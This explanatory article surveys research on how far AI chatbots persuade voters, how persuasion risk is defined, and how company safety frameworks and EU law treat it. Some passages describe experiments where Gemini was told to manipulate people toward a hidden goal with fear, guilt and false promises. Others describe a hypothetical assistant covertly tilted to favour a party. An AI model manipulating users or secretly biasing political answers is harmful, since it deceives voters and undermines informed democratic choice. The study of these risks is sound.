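# How persuadable voters are by AI, and what persuasion risk means for democratic elections

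## Background: chatbots, campaigns and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. In elections, it covers campaign messages drafted by AI and conversations in which an AI system argues with a voter about a candidate, party or policy. Campaigns have long used leaflets, television advertisements and doorstep volunteers to win people over, but an AI system can answer each voter's objections in thousands of conversations at once, at low cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites warnings from scholars, governments and industry leaders that such systems could manipulate public opinion and deepen polarisation. Persuadability is how far a person's attitude or behaviour shifts, on average, when an argument reaches them. Persuasion risk is the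 danger that AI persuasion harms a democracy, and a population can be fairly persuadable without this risk being large.

### How a chatbot comes to take a side

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, a fragment of a word at a time. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, lets people exchange messages with a model of this kind. The model uses the whole conversation so far as input for each reply.

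The easiest way to make a chatbot argue for a position is a system prompt, written instructions that the chatbot's operator places before the conversation and that users normally don't see. Chen and colleagues used one to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition, the lower fee that American public colleges charge residents of their state. The prompt also asked for an eighth-grade reading level, signs of listening and compassion, and answers to likely counter-arguments, all advice from earlier research on persuasive conversations. The exchanges were short, with the median participant typing about 100 words and the chatbot about 260. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gave the model a position to defend and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies.

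Post-training, which is further training after the initial training on text, changes the model's internal numbers, whereas a prompt does not. During post-training, developers usually reward helpful and polite replies. If they instead rewarded replies that had shifted people's opinions, the model could argue more persuasively under any prompt.

### What a randomised experiment measures

Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that favours a candidate, and afterwards 45% say they would vote for that candidate. This does not show whether the chatbot persuaded anyone, since 45% may have supported the candidate all along. To find out, researchers can run a randomised experiment in which they recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign each person to talk to the chatbot (the treatment group) or not (the control group). The control group often gets a placebo, a similar task unrelated to the issue. In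 *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) gave control participants a neutral text, for example on the history of skiing. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the outset only by chance, even in traits no one measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the treatment explains the difference.

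If 400 of the 1,000 people in the control group support the candidate, and 450 of the 1,000 in the treatment group do, the average effect is 45% minus 40%, or 5 percentage points (pp). The same average would result if the treatment gained the candidate 50 supporters and lost none, or if it gained 100 and lost 50.

A new sample of 2,000 people would give a slightly different gap. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. Here the interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 pp. It excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant, but the true effect could still be trivial or very large. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between 3.6 and 6.4 pp.

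Many studies use rating scales instead of a yes-or-no question. To compare results across scales, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. When voters split evenly between two candidates, the SD of the vote is 50 pp, so 1 pp equals 0.02 SD and the 5 pp above comes to about 0.1 SD. In a study by Bai and colleagues, an AI-written message raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from 1.9 to 5.3.

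Theirs was a survey experiment, in which recruited participants meet the message inside a questionnaire and can hardly avoid it. A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary surroundings, and there many of the people whom researchers assign to a message never receive it. Imagine an email that invites 1,000 voters to talk to the chatbot, while another 1,000 get no email. Only 200 of the invited voters take up the offer. Later, 41% of the invited group support the candidate against 40% of the others. The effect of being assigned to the treatment, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is 1 pp. If the email did nothing to the 800 who ignored it, and nobody in the control group found the chatbot by another route, then the 200 must account for the whole difference:

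effect among those reached = effect of assignment ÷ share reached = 1 pp ÷ 0.20 = 5 pp

A campaign deciding whether to send the emails needs the 1 pp estimate, and anyone who wants to know how persuasive the chatbot is needs the 5 pp estimate. Skipping the division and comparing the 200 voters who talked to the chatbot with everyone else could be misleading. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, warns against such comparisons because people who depart from their assignment are probably not a random subset. Voters who accept an invitation to discuss politics with a machine are likely to differ from those who delete it.

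The interval around the 1 pp estimate runs from roughly −3.3 to 5.3 pp, and dividing by the contact rate of 0.20 widens it to roughly −16 to 27 pp. Low contact rates can therefore make even a fairly large field experiment almost uninformative about the effect on the people it reached.

### Why a persuasive-sounding message may not persuade

Asking people how convincing they find a message is much cheaper than measuring whether it changes their views. Campaigns do this, and so have AI companies. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for classing its o1 model as a "medium" persuasion risk based mainly on such ratings. A reader who already agrees with a message may rate it highly even though it cannot shift their view any further.

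Ratings are a poor guide to which of two messages will persuade more, even though, as their defenders point out, people who rate a message highly also tend to change their views more. For example, readers might give message A an average of 7 out of 10 and shift by 2 points, while readers of message B give it a 6 and shift by 4. Even if the most impressed readers of each message shifted the most, a campaign that went by the ratings would pick A, the less persuasive message. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs, not significantly better than chance. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), campaign professionals did no better than laypeople at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues.

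### From receiving a message to counting votes

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives the standard account in political science of how messages change opinions. A person must first receive a message, which means encountering and understanding it, and then accept it. People who follow an issue closely receive more of what politicians and the media say about it. They are also better at resisting it, because people reject an argument that conflicts with their existing leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict.

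The two tendencies work against each other. In an invented example, someone who follows politics closely might have a 90% chance of receiving a given message and a 5% chance of accepting it once received, for a 4.5% chance of changing their mind. Someone who avoids the news might have chances of 10% and 30%, or 3% overall, and someone in between might have chances of 50% and 20%, or 10% overall. Two decades later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller still thought the core model sound but conceded that the book had given too much weight to the issue positions that elites can induce people to state in surveys, and too little to opinions that elites cannot easily shape.

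Chen and colleagues applied the two steps to chatbots and pointed out that nearly all research on AI persuasion starts at the second, because study participants are paid to receive the argument. A real campaign has to get voters' attention first.

For persuasion to affect an election, three more things have to happen. The change must last until the person votes. It must lead to action, since a person can come to like a candidate and still not vote. And the net number of changed votes must be large enough to matter in a particular contest. These steps come after reaching voters and getting them to accept the message, and losses multiply across all five. In the email example, a 5 pp effect among the people who talked to the chatbot was 1 pp among everyone invited. If half of that faded before election day, 0.5 pp would be left, and some of the voters still persuaded would not turn out.

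### What campaigns achieved before AI

A number such as 5 pp is hard to judge without knowing what ordinary campaigning does, which is why *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares chatbots with campaign advertisements. For real campaigns in the field, the usual reference is Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They pooled 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns' mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine studies of their own. The existing experiments gave these averages, mostly for people whom the campaign actually reached:

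| Contest and timing | Average effect on vote choice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 pp | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 pp | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primary | 4.51 pp | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 pp | 1.44 to 5.03 |

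The top-line estimate is about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Kalla and Broockman consider this effectively zero. The evidence for primaries is weaker than for ballot measures because it comes from only seven estimates and the interval includes zero.

Their own studies followed canvassers from Working America, a labour-affiliated group, in 2015 and 2016. Voters first answered a long online survey on many subjects. In the experiments, canvassers opened with the same words at every door, identified the voter, and then delivered either the political script or a placebo. The researchers could therefore compare only people who had answered the door, without having to divide the effect by the contact rate, which makes estimates less precise. In the experiments that measured outcomes in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average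 effect was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction from the one intended, give or take 2 pp. Pooling all the studies of personal contact near a general election gave an average effect of 0.58 pp, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

The same organisation moved voters by about 11 pp in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, so incompetent canvassers are not the explanation. In Ohio, its canvassing in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 SD, roughly 6 pp, but that gain had vanished by election day. Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to party labels and competing messages. In a general election, most people choose by party label, which primaries and ballot measures don't offer, and by October they have already heard whatever a canvasser might tell them.

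When an experiment randomises individual voters, the opposing campaign cannot know whom to win back, which answers the older objection that campaigns do persuade but the two sides cancel out. Still, the findings do not show that campaigns don't matter. They don't cover what happens when a candidate changes position, and other experiments show that canvassing can raise turnout. Kalla and Broockman also make an exception for campaigns that spend heavily on finding persuadable voters when the opposing candidate holds unusually unpopular positions.

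Television advertising appears only slightly more persuasive. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments run between March and November 2016, in which 34,000 Americans saw either one or more of 49 presidential campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the targeted candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Their effect on vote intention was 0.7 pp and not statistically significant. Attack advertisements had about the same effect as positive ones, and effects were similar in battleground states and elsewhere, so the small average did not conceal large effects in some groups. The experiments measured the effect of additional advertisements in a country that already had a great many, and could not measure the effect of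 a whole campaign. The researchers note that such small effects could still decide a close race.

Later estimates of advertising's effect are slightly higher. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on the complete archive of 146 experiments that American campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, had run on 617 advertisements with more than 500,000 respondents. Immediately after viewing, the average advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.8 pp in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 pp in other races that year, and 2.3 pp in the 2018 races. Familiarity with the candidates probably explains part of the difference. In four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election, with 291 messages and 113,742 people, Broockman and Kalla found that information persuaded voters more when it was about candidates they knew less about.

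Persuasion effects are likely to be larger in a survey than in a live campaign. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that survey experiments isolate a message from the noise that surrounds it in a real election. When Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements in the field and counted actual votes by precinct, the effect was again small. The effect of an AI conversation inside a survey, with opinions measured minutes later, should therefore be compared with the 0.8 to 2.3 pp that advertisements achieve under similar conditions, because almost any survey result would look alarming next to the 0.13 pp from the field.

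## What counts as persuasion risk in a democracy

Candidates in an election have to win over people who don't already support them, and a voter who hears a good argument about taxes and changes their mind is doing what voters ideally do in democratic theory. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) recall the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a debate in which only the better argument has any force. So whether a 5-percentage-point shift in an experiment indicates a danger depends on what one thinks the harm would be.

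Persuasion risk has at least four definitions. Some AI companies have looked at how strongly a model can change people's views. Many ethicists, and to some extent European lawmakers, object to manipulation, which depends on how people are persuaded rather than how much their views change. Political scientists tend to compare AI with existing campaigns. Others worry about who controls the arguments that millions of people read, and whether those people end up misinformed or distrustful. The definition determines what a researcher has to measure, and it can change whether a chatbot counts as dangerous.

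### Capability: how far a model can move people

Under the capability definition, a model becomes risky once it can shift people's views by a large amount, whoever uses it and whatever arguments it makes. This definition is practical for developers because they can measure that shift in a survey experiment before release, when nobody yet knows who will use the model or for what. Honest and dishonest uses are also hard to separate at that stage, because an operator can switch a persuasive model between them by rewriting its system prompt.

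OpenAI took this approach in December 2023 in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling potentially catastrophic risks from its models. The framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on a scale from low to critical. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised at the time not to release any model above medium risk. The "medium" rating o1 received for persuasion was therefore the highest that allowed release.

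In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, sets five criteria for the risks that the company tracks:

- there is a plausible path from the AI capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
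- the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm is immediate or impossible to put right.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones persuasion failed to meet. It also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

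Persuasion is most likely to fail the severity criterion. A chatbot could swing a national election by deceiving voters without killing anyone or doing measurable economic damage. A sceptic could add that propagandists were already effective with the tools of 2021. Elections fit the last criterion better, since courts rarely annul a national result because voters were misinformed. OpenAI can reasonably reserve its emergency procedures for pandemics and cyberattacks, but that decision reflects how it defines severe harm and is not evidence that models persuade weakly.

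OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated a new model "Critical" for cybersecurity. A replacement for the framework was on the way by then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's policies in May 2026, when the company published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and EU rules. One of the four risks it covers is harmful manipulation, including election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for the other risks, which are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but gives none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release instead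 of testing the model beforehand. There is a case for this, since influence operations depend on accounts, audiences and money as well as on the model, but monitoring can only catch a campaign that has already begun.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety policy five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own, and the April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model outside the company, Google would need a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

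This threshold covers more than capability, since the model's abilities must be manipulative and the harm must be severe. It is also vague, because Google gives no figure in percentage points. Google calls the threshold exploratory and has not given manipulation one of the lower warning levels it introduced in 2026 for some other risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment with little outside accountability, a criticism that applies especially to a threshold with no figure.

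Even a precise threshold would not account for whether voters ever hear the model's arguments. It also would not distinguish informing people from misleading them, since a shift of 5 percentage points looks the same in the results either way.

### Process: manipulation as the harm

The alternative is to look at how the change came about. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define "persuasion" as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into two kinds. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but playing on someone's emotions can be manipulative without any false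 statements. The definition applies to what a model writes and does not require intent, so it avoids the question of whether software can have intentions.

Manipulation causes a process harm even when it fails, because it disrespects the person's capacity to reason. It may also cause an outcome harm if the person then makes a bad choice. Rational persuasion can end badly too. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to cook a nutritious meal for a child, but cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Similarly, a voter who hears only accurate arguments could still help elect a disastrous government, though on the process definition nobody would have wronged that voter.

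The two are fairly easy to distinguish in theory, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that they are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Politics has many mixed cases too, such as a warning that a town's flood defences will fail, which appeals to fear but may also tell residents something they need to know. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation as such, since giving people reasons that bear on their own lives is part of arguing well. It becomes harmful when a manipulator uses the same knowledge of a person to find a weakness to exploit.

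Selective truth is the hardest case to judge in elections. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the features that can make AI persuasion harmful. But campaign leaflets routinely leave out the other side's best points, and few people would call them all manipulative. One difference is that readers expect a party leaflet to be one-sided, whereas many people who ask a chatbot a question expect a balanced answer.

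Applying the process definition requires examining what the model writes, because the size of the opinion change is little help. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, personal finance and health. One group talked to a version of the model that was told to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another talked to a version that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third read information cards that favoured one side.

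A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy, and both did better than the cards. The tactics seemed to help on other topics, where the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing beliefs about investments and at reversing their preferences between two food supplements.

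Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure a model's tendency to manipulate separately from whether the manipulation succeeds. The results support this, but the validity of a count of manipulative tactics depends on which tactics are on the list. For example, an appeal to fear counts whether or not the fear is justified.

#### Manipulation in EU law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

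A deceptive election chatbot could meet the first two conditions and still fall outside the ban, because voting for the wrong candidate may not count as significant harm to the voter or to anyone else. Akbulut and colleagues describe Article 5 as a definition based mainly on outcomes. They did not require significant harm in their own tests, partly because an ethical experiment cannot inflict it, and partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

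The Act deals with elections more directly in Annex III, which lists "high-risk" uses. These include AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, but not tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for campaign logistics. High-risk systems remain legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A system can fall into this category without manipulating anyone, so an honest chatbot that a party builds to win votes is covered. A general assistant that happens to sway voters probably isn't, because its provider didn't intend it to.

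These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, a party can offer European voters a persuasive chatbot without meeting the high-risk requirements, though Article 5 still applies.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Harmful manipulation is one of the risks that signatories must assess, which explains why it reappeared in OpenAI's policy after the company had stopped tracking persuasion. The code requires developers to have an approach to the risk, but judging by OpenAI's, that approach can be quite thin.

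#### Citizens' deliberation as a yardstick

Most AI influence on political views will fall between a flawless argument and an obvious trick, and people who disagree about politics will also disagree about which changes of mind were improvements. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the effect of talking to a chatbot with the effect of careful discussion among citizens, and proposes this comparison as a standard that people can use without first resolving their political disagreements.

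The discussions come from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups, let them question experts who disagree, and then poll them again. The second poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. If chatbots move opinion in the same direction as these discussions, that is some reason to think their influence is benign.

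Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six widely used models. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of the policy topics, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to argue for anything, unlike in most persuasion experiments.

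About 44% of those who discussed policy said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about AI. These averages count movement in either direction and include small changes that people would have made anyway when answering a second time. The comparison with deliberation is more informative. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift the same way after chatbot conversations as it had in the polls, on both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the AI questions (p = 0.01). The people who had talked about travel showed no such pattern.

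The resemblance had limits. The spread of people's answers fell by about 0.13 points after deliberation but rose by about 0.1 after chatbot conversations. The rise may mean little, since the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the chatbot conversations. Talking with fellow citizens who disagree may bring people closer together in a way that talking to a chatbot doesn't, even when the chatbot gives them the same information.

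Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because its authority comes from a fair procedure rather than a list of correct opinions. But it measures only the outcome of talking to a chatbot, so a chatbot that frightened people into the views they would have reached through deliberation would pass. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts don't prove similar mechanisms, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls. Because the polls concerned policy proposals (half of the topics were about chatbots), the benchmark offers no guidance on whether a chatbot should move votes between two candidates.

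### Comparison: doing better than an ordinary campaign

Chen and colleagues define the risk more practically. Campaigns already spend large sums to move votes, often with misleading material, and democracies have tolerated this. Under this definition, AI adds to the danger only if it moves more votes than existing methods or moves them more cheaply. Showing that requires knowing the effect on people who receive the message, the cost of reaching them, and how many people a campaign could reach in practice.

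In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots persuade voters somewhat more cheaply than traditional campaigning does. They still concluded that chatbots posed no substantial threat, because campaigns had no good way to get large numbers of voters to talk to one. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

The comparison guards against the common mistake of blaming AI for effects that a leaflet would also have had. Both companies' policies include a similar comparison: OpenAI requires that harms be net new, and Google requires that they be additional. But the baselines differ. OpenAI compares with the tools of around 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Chen and colleagues with current campaign practice. Current practice will change as campaigns adopt AI. If every party used persuasive chatbots in 2030, a new one might look no worse than standard practice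 even though voters were facing far more persuasion than in 2020. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes more outdated over time.

The larger weakness is that this definition treats all votes alike, however a campaign won them. A cheap chatbot that accurately explains tax policy to people who never read the news would count as a serious threat, while an expensive one that lies to them would not. The definition also ignores which side has the technology. Halving the cost per vote may not change the result much if two parties of similar size both do it, but it may if only one can.

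### Power and knowledge: who supplies the arguments

Some critics think the number of votes a chatbot moves is the wrong thing to worry about. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that AI persuasion would be a problem if only a few controlled it, even if it were honest and no better than human persuasion. McKenna sets aside liars and foreign agents and considers chatbots that offer genuine reasons for conclusions their owners believe.

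McKenna does not think an individual is irrational to listen to such a chatbot. Rational people change their minds in response to good arguments, and people make mistakes just as AI systems do. McKenna is also only half convinced that people who rely on AI for summaries and arguments will lose the ability to think critically, since nobody has explained step by step why a convenient tool would make everyone else stop arguing.

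McKenna is most persuaded by an argument about supply. Most political questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one can think of them all on their own. People therefore depend on what McKenna calls a "marketplace of arguments", which includes friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks, to provide a reasonably representative selection. Producing arguments used to take time and labour, which limited how much of the market any one supplier could fill. AI removes most of that limit, but only for those with the money and computing power to run it on a large scale, and they could fill the market with arguments for their own side. The public as a whole could then see a lopsided selection, even if every argument were sound and every reader responded sensibly.

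Press barons and social media companies already have some of this power, as McKenna acknowledges in comparing it to technology companies' control over what people see online. A harder problem is that nobody can say neutrally what a representative selection would look like, because people's views on an issue affect where they think the balance of argument lies. In American politics, both left and right suspect that the other side's views are built into popular models, and in 2025 such suspicions became government policy through an executive order on "woke AI".

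Persuasion risk also includes harm to voters' knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues raise the worry that AI could change people's views in ways unrelated to the truth, crowding out better sources. If democracy works partly because informed citizens make better collective decisions, false beliefs do damage even when they don't change any votes. The accuracy of AI systems' political claims is a separate question. Measuring this harm would mean testing what voters know as well as whom they support.

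Loss of trust is the vaguest of these concerns. Chen and colleagues cite a scenario in which a foreign power floods a country with personalised political content until people lose confidence in democracy. Such a campaign could succeed without favouring any candidate, by convincing each side that the other had cheated.

These harms belong together because they affect the information a whole society shares more than they affect any single voter. Including them complicates the definition of persuasion risk, because a researcher would need to know what share of political questions go to each AI provider, which way the answers lean, how much voters know, and how much they trust election results. No single number summarizes all of these, and none of the company thresholds is meant to.

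### Three cases on which the definitions disagree

Three invented examples show how much depends on the definition of persuasion risk. A campaign runs a chatbot that makes only accurate claims and moves vote intention by 10 percentage points among the people who talk to it. A rival campaign's chatbot constantly makes false claims but changes nobody's vote. The company behind an assistant used by fifty million voters adjusts its answers to favour one party very slightly, which raises support for that party among those voters by 0.2 percentage points.

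| Definition | Accurate chatbot, 10 pp | Deceptive chatbot, no votes moved | Assistant with a slight tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Risky | Not risky | Not risky |
| Process | Acceptable, unless its omissions mislead | Harmful | Harmful if users expect neutrality |
| Comparison | Risky if it can reach enough voters at a reasonable cost | Not risky | Risky |
| Power and knowledge | Depends on who controls it | Harmful if it spreads false beliefs or distrust | Risky |

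Judged by capability alone, the accurate chatbot would be alarming, because its effect of 10 percentage points is more than four times the largest average effect found for campaign advertisements in surveys. Google's threshold might not apply, because the chatbot has not manipulated anyone, although a model this persuasive could probably manipulate people if its operator asked it to. Article 5 would not apply, but Annex III would from December 2027, because the campaign built the chatbot to win votes.

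Under the comparison definition, the risk depends on how many voters the chatbot reaches. If 1% of the electorate talked to it, it would move the overall vote by 0.1 pp. An advertisement with an effect of 0.8 pp that half the electorate watched would move it by 0.4 pp. For someone concerned about power, the risk depends on whether other parties could run a similar chatbot. If they could, a form of campaigning that is more persuasive than the present one and equally accurate might even be an improvement.

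The deceptive chatbot is harmless by any measure that counts votes. El-Sayed and colleagues would still call it a process harm. Their standard is stricter than the law, since Article 5 applies only when the deception leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Deception that changes no votes can still matter, because tactics that fail on one subject may succeed on another, as the finance and health results suggest. It can also damage trust in the result. Someone who never intended to vote for a candidate may come to believe a lie that the candidate took bribes, and be less willing to accept the result if that candidate wins.

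The usual tests are worst at catching the tilted assistant. A rise of 0.2 pp among 50 million voters is 100,000 extra supporters, enough to decide a close election if they are in the right places. Winning them costs the company little money because it already has its audience, so the assistant fails the comparison test. This is just the kind of power that worries McKenna. But in a capability test, 0.2 pp would look trivial, if it showed up at all. A simple experiment on an evenly divided electorate would need nearly a million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

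Inspecting the conversations one at a time might not help either, because each answer could be true and only slightly selective. Whether the tilt counts as manipulation depends largely on whether users think they are getting a neutral answer. If the tilt were an accident of training, Annex III would not cover it, and McKenna, who reserves the word "persuasion" for deliberate influence, would not call it persuasion, even though there would still be 100,000 extra supporters. An auditor's best chance of detecting the tilt would be to ask the assistant thousands of matched questions about both parties and compare the answers. This could reveal the tilt but not how many votes it had changed.

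## How far AI conversations move voters' views

The earliest experiments on AI persuasion gave people a single written message to read. Bai and colleagues ran theirs in November and December 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old models. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI-written messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Across four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, the average gain was 3.2 points. Messages from ordinary people worked about as well. They raised support for the smoking ban by 3.4 points and for the weapons ban by 2.4, and neither result differed significantly from the AI's. In the weapons experiment, 94% of those who read an AI-written message thought a human had written it.

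*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) compared short propaganda texts from GPT-3 with human-written ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) later pooled seven such studies, including this one, and noted that the earliest results slightly favoured humans.

Early evidence that a conversation persuades better than a leaflet was weak. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue about controversial issues in American politics. Neither tailoring the message to the reader nor turning it into a dialogue made it clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Studies published from the end of 2025 found much larger effects.

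### Three national elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns. In late summer 2024 they recruited 2,306 Americans, who placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump). Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages, over about six minutes, with a chatbot that backed one of the two candidates. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot backed and whether it talked about policies or personality. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, the chatbot was instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their countries' 2025 elections.

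The main results of these three experiments are differences between two groups that chatbots tried to persuade in opposite directions, because no participant talked to a neutral chatbot. The Canadian and Polish figures in the table are for chatbots that were allowed to use facts.

| Election | Gap in candidate preference, in points out of 100 | Gap in stated vote for the more left-wing candidate | Gap in stated vote for the more right-wing candidate |
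|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 3.1 pp (Harris) | 2.2 pp (Trump) |
| Canada | 10.0 | 8.4 pp (Carney) | 9.8 pp (Poilievre) |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | 9.5 pp (Trzaskowski) | 6.3 pp (Nawrocki) |
| Poland, runoff | not reported | 11.4 pp (Trzaskowski) | 13.3 pp (Nawrocki) |

All of these gaps are statistically significant, though the ones outside the United States are imprecise. For instance, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in Nawrocki's first-round vote runs from 2.2 to 10.3 percentage points.

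The gaps in the table combine the effects of both sides' persuasion, whereas advertising experiments measure one side's effect against a placebo. The gaps are therefore not directly comparable to the 0.8 pp effect of the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race. The change in people's answers from before the conversation to after it is a better match, though a rough one. By that measure, the pro-Harris chatbot added 2.1 pp to Harris's support and the pro-Trump chatbot added 1.4 pp to Trump's. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 pp for Mark Carney and 7.2 pp for Pierre Poilievre. So a six-minute conversation about the American presidential race had roughly two to three times the effect of a television advertisement, and the Canadian conversations had considerably larger effects.

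David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, told Scientific American that the results go against the usual belief that people's political views are extremely hard to change. The American figures only partly support this. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one, but few people changed how they planned to vote. The scale runs from one candidate to the other, so someone can move 4 points towards Trump and still firmly support Harris. Lisa Argyle, who studies the same questions, told the magazine that the chatbot made people feel warmer about the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own.

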